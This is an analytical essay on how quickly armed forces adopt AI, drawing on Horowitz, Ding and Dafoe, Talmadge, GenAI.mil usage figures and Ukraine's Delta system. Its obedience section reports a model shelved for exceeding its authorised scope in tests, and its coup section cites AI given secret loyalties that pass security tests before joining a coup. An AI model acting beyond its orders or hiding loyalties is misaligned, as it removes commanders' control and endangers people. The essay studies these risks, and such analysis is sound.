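Money is unlikely to hold back a rich state that only wants to use AI. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* reports that the Pentagon awarded four leading AI companies contracts worth up to $800 million in total. That is a small sum for the Pentagon. Secure computers and networks cost more, but armies need many of those anyway.

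The organisational changes are harder to make. A headquarters has to decide which orders software may draft, who answers for them and which staff posts it no longer needs. It also has to find another way to train young officers, who now learn to plan by doing the work that the software would take over. Colonels who built their careers on that work may be unwilling to help with these changes.

If this is right, the armies with the most money won't necessarily make the best use of AI. In the Council on Foreign Relations' 2025 podcast *The New Weapons of War, With Michael Horowitz*, Horowitz gives the example of Prussia, which beat France in 1870 by working out how to use railways, rifles and the telegraph together, though it had invented none of them. Britain invented the aircraft carrier but then used it mainly to spot for battleships.

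The theory's weak point is that organisational capital is hard to measure before a war. Horowitz used the age of terrorist groups as a sign of how rigid they were, and critics writing for H-Diplo/ISSF, an academic review forum, replied that size would be a better sign. A planner who wants to know whether the Chinese or the American army is more flexible has no obvious measure either. Inferring an army's organisational capital from how well it adopts AI would be circular, because the theory is supposed to explain adoption.

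### The long delay before electricity changed armies

*Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) gives the best historical argument that AI will affect armies late. It studies general-purpose technologies, which keep improving, have uses almost everywhere and depend on changes in other technologies. Electricity is the standard example. A factory gained little by replacing its steam engine with one electric motor. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building, so American industry took until the 1920s to benefit fully from generators introduced in the 1870s.

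Armed forces also took decades to make full use of radio and electricity. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, and the Royal Navy's ships carried radio by 1900. The navy had a patchy global network by 1914, but the German air force did not have a complete set of radio equipment until 1938. The Royal Navy began firing guns electrically in the early 1870s, but in 1914 only about half its battle fleet could aim and fire all its guns from one central position.

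The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it fully. Many senior officers saw radio as a threat because it let people on land give orders to captains at sea, who had been their own masters. According to one historian whom Ding and Dafoe quote, it took the First World War, several acts of Congress and presidential orders to finish the change.

Ding and Dafoe conclude that general-purpose technologies affect armies broadly, through many small improvements, but only after a long wait. They date the current wave of AI from the early 2010s. If AI follows electricity's timetable, they think the wait could last until around the 2050s.

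That date refers to widespread use, but some earlier uses of electricity mattered a great deal. British radio intelligence tracked German submarines in the First World War and, according to one assessment, was the most important single factor in their defeat. A government that ignored radio in 1914 because armies were not yet fully electrified would have made a serious mistake.

It is also unclear from what date AGI's delay should be measured. Radar depends on principles that Hertz discovered in 1888, but British scientists only began serious work on it in the 1930s. It was in use early in the Second World War, partly because armed forces already had generators, radios and electricians. An AGI that arrived in 2030 might likewise reach headquarters that already had the data, networks and habits that earlier AI required, so its delay could be much shorter than electricity's. Ding and Dafoe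 themselves note some evidence that the delay is getting shorter for new general-purpose technologies, and that a single historical case isn't enough to settle the matter.

### Whether AI could speed up its own adoption

Electricity could not rewrite a training manual or redesign a factory. An AGI might do both, so it could shorten its own delay. How much it could do so depends on what causes the delay:

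new delay = old delay × (1 − p + p ÷ s)

Here p is the share of the delay that comes from work AI can speed up, and s is how many times faster that work goes. Suppose the old delay is 40 years and AI does its share ten times faster. If that share is half, the delay falls to 22 years. If it is 90%, the delay falls to less than eight. If half of the delay comes from things AI can't speed up, 20 years would remain however fast the AI worked. The formula assumes that the steps happen one after another, so it overstates the delay if an army can take several at once.

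Some of the work is clearly the kind AI can do. Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, reports that the Pentagon is testing AI agents on parts of its "authority to operate" process, the security approval that software needs before it can run on military networks. Much of that process is writing long compliance documents. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* describes how engineers working in a tent with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division built an agent that cut a cyber task from 100 hours to 15.

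In the second example, AI did not speed up every part of the work. The engineers still had to go to the unit to learn how it worked, and they relied on the cyber officers involved to persuade others to use the agent. The figures come from the head of the team and concern one office task.

AI can also add new delays. MeriTalk reports a software company executive's warning about combining data. Maintenance schedules, deployment plans and supply records may each be safe to share among the people who need them, but an AI that reads all of them could work out which units will be least ready for war in two months. That information is far more sensitive than any one document. Security officials then have to approve what the AI might infer as well as what it reads.

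The delay caused by resistance like that of the American captains is probably the hardest to shorten. An AI can write a convincing case for change, but a senior officer who stands to lose authority may understand the case and still oppose it. War overcame much of that resistance in 1917 and has done so again in Ukraine. The pace of peacetime adoption is therefore a poor guide to how fast an army would change once it started losing.

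### Rulers who might trust software more than their officers

Some armies adopt good methods slowly because their rulers fear coups and so have reason not to delegate to junior officers. Talmadge (2016), in *Different Threats, Different Militaries*, argues that a coup endangers a ruler more immediately than a foreign army does. A ruler usually has time to recover from a misjudged border war but not from misjudging the risk of a coup, so he will often accept a weaker army if it is less likely to overthrow him.

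*Civil-military Pathologies and Defeat in War*, by Talmadge and Vipin Narang, finds that states whose regimes try to make themselves coup-proof are substantially less likely to win wars against other states.

Software might seem safer to a ruler who fears a coup, since soldiers don't admire it and it has no ambition to replace him. Talmadge identifies four practices that rulers distort to prevent coups. The table's entries on how AI might affect these practices are inferences, because she wrote before that was a practical question.

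| Practice | What a ruler who fears a coup does | How software might help | What would remain difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion | Promotes loyal officers and removes successful ones | It supplies planning skill that the loyal officers lack | Somebody still has to lead frightened soldiers |
| Training | Limits exercises, especially near the capital | Staffs rehearse in simulations without moving any troops | Soldiers need practice on real ground |
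| Command | Keeps even tactical decisions at the top | It makes quick local decisions within limits he sets | If jamming cuts the link, he can't supervise it |
| Information | Stops officers from sharing reports with each other | It combines all their reports without letting them meet | Officers who fear punishment still send false reports |

Horowitz expects autocracies to feel this temptation. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that governments that don't trust their people have a stronger incentive to rely on AI instead of them. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* warns, much as Aschenbrenner does, that obedient AI could free rulers from the need for human cooperation, which now limits even dictators.

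The same paper also gives the ruler a good reason to hesitate. The people who build an AI could give it a secret loyalty to themselves, and military robots might pass every security test before taking part in a coup. The ruler may have replaced the threat from several hundred colonels with a threat from a dozen programmers, who are easier to watch but could do more damage at once.

Talmadge's work suggests that a ruler who fears his own army wouldn't rely on AI software alone to protect him. Many rulers create a separate force to guard against the army, such as the Soviet secret police or Iran's Revolutionary Guards. They usually weaken the regular army as well, because they can't be sure that the guards would defeat it. A ruler with an AI staff might do the same, and use the AI mainly to watch his officers. Better surveillance could make him feel safe enough to allow more training, or it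 could frighten the officers further.

AI could also help coup plotters. Removing gifted officers protects a ruler because mediocre ones struggle to organise a coup. If any colonel could ask a capable AI for a plan, that protection would be weaker.

Delegation to software seems most likely in work that involves few people, such as air defence or long-range drones. It seems least likely to produce good infantry, who need trained sergeants whatever the headquarters does. It would also matter more in some autocracies than in others. Talmadge finds that one-party states with strong institutions usually have little to fear from coups, and she lists North Vietnam among the armies that came close to her model of good practice. But between 1937 and 1941 the Soviet Union, a one-party state under Stalin, adopted the practices of a regime that feared its army, so that rule can't be relied on in every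 case.

### What armed forces were using in 2025 and 2026

Official announcements often fail to distinguish between a contract, a trial and daily use. The American figures are the easiest to separate in this way. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a portal that gives its staff access to commercial AI models. By early February 2026 it had over one million users, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026). Edwards gives 1.7 million users and more than 100,000 custom agents by July. Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reports a higher user figure for September. The department has about three million military and civilian staff.

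The portal is used routinely and on a remarkable scale, but mostly as office software. BGR reports that early users praised it for writing memos, slides and award packages, and that some doubted it would ever do more for fighting power. *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) describes another office use. Usage is high partly because the Pentagon made the portal mandatory, as *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon's AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026) reports.

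American forces already use Maven in real operations, while the DASH battle-planning tools were still being tested, so adoption has gone further in finding targets than in deciding what to do about them. Annett and Giordano describe a 2026 departmental AI strategy and a defence act, both aimed at faster integration, but recommend that doctrine define where AI may inform or speed up a commander's decisions. In 2025, Horowitz gave the Pentagon a grade between C+ and B− for how quickly it was adopting new technology.

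The best public evidence on China concerns purchases. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, analysed 2,857 AI-related contract awards that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024. These official documents show broad and serious interest. But they don't show whether the products worked or whether any brigade uses them, and China has fought no major war in which outsiders could find out.

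Ukraine has gone furthest in using AI in daily combat. In August 2025 its Defence Ministry announced that it had extended Delta, a digital system that combines reports from drones, sensors and units on a shared map, to all levels of its forces. Software also steers many drones over the last part of their flight. Ukraine has done much of the reorganisation that adoption requires, such as creating a separate branch for drones in 2024. Yet even Ukraine, which has the strongest reasons to adopt AI quickly, has mainly used it for observation and aiming, while people still choose most targets and plan the operations.

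### Obedience as a military requirement

Armies also need to know that a system will do what they tell it and nothing else. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

A model that sometimes exceeds its orders might be very good at planning and still be unusable in a headquarters. A commander who authorises it to move supplies needs to be sure that it won't also redirect the artillery, even if that would help. If a system takes 1,000 actions a day and stays within its orders in 99.9% of them, the chance of at least one breach each day is about 63%, assuming that failures are independent. A breach might be as minor as sending a lorry down the wrong road or as serious as a strike across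 a border that the government had promised to respect.

Commanders can require a person to approve each action, but that loses much of the speed they wanted from the system. They can also restrict what the system can access, which is safer but limits how much of a staff's work it can do.

Human officers exceed their orders too, and armies that use mission command want them to depart from a plan that no longer makes sense. But an army knows its officers individually and can punish them, and they rarely all make the same mistake at the same time, as copies of one model might.

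This obstacle may be weaker than it looks. OpenAI's decision concerned a public release, and a government at war might accept a risk that a company would not. Graham reports that the Pentagon's top AI officer has already called "unilateral disarmament" the wrong response to proposals for slowing AI development. Annett and Giordano think competition makes institutions less willing to spend time on careful evaluation. Armies could therefore adopt unreliable systems early and discover the failures in combat, so faster adoption would not necessarily make them better.

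### How long one side could keep a lead

If one country developed AGI first, its lead would matter only while its rivals lacked something similar. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. Most leading Chinese models have open weights, while the best American ones are closed, so the estimate also roughly indicates the gap between open and closed models.

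The average gap between the two countries' models, seven months, is short compared with the time armies take to change. The Pentagon announced in February 2026 that ChatGPT would join GenAI.mil, but the model arrived only at the end of August, according to Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. Adding one commercial chatbot to an existing portal took almost as long as that gap.

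The inventor of a new model can lose its lead if it reorganises more slowly than a rival. Suppose the inventor's army gets the model at once and needs three years to reorganise around it. Its rival gets an equivalent model seven months later but reorganises in two years. The rival is ready after 31 months, five months before the inventor.

Public releases may understate the gap, however. A company can use a model internally for months before anyone outside sees it, and OpenAI built GPT-6.1 Astra but didn't release it. A government with early access to such models could have a longer lead than Epoch's comparison suggests. A seven-month lead would also matter more if AI had made weapons research much faster.

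Horowitz expects a military's technological lead to last longest when the technology is expensive and purely military. Stealth aircraft gave the United States a long advantage partly because no company had a commercial reason to develop them. AI is mostly commercial, and Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, likens it more to electricity or the combustion engine than to a specific weapon. He raises the possibility that commercial AI will spread quickly and narrow the gap between armed forces.

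Ding and Dafoe disagree. They think general-purpose technologies favour armies that can draw on a large civilian industry, because such technologies need skilled people almost everywhere. Russia jammed Japanese radios as early as 1904, but it had no leading electrical companies and few trained technicians. At Tannenberg in 1914, one of Russia's two main armies had 25 telephones. The Germans could read Russian orders sent by radio, and captured about 100,000 men. Russia's general backwardness doesn't fully explain this, because its navy kept much closer to Britain in submarines, which required a narrower set of skills.

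A country that downloads a capable model could be in a similar position. It would have the same weights as everyone else, but it might lack engineers to connect the model to its radios, clean records of its own units, or officers who can tell when the advice is wrong. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (Lindsay, 2023) adds that commercial AI succeeds partly because of favourable institutions, which war may not provide. An army can't rely on accurate addresses and open roads as a delivery company can, because its enemy will falsify the addresses and block the roads. Only practice against such an enemy can teach a staff how far to trust its software.

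An AGI could reduce some of these shortages by acting as engineer and instructor, so armed forces with access to it may learn to use it well faster than they did with radio. Some uses also need very little reorganisation. A small team could use a new model to carry out a cyber attack in the week it received the model, without any change to how battalions train. A seven-month lead could be more than enough for such attacks.
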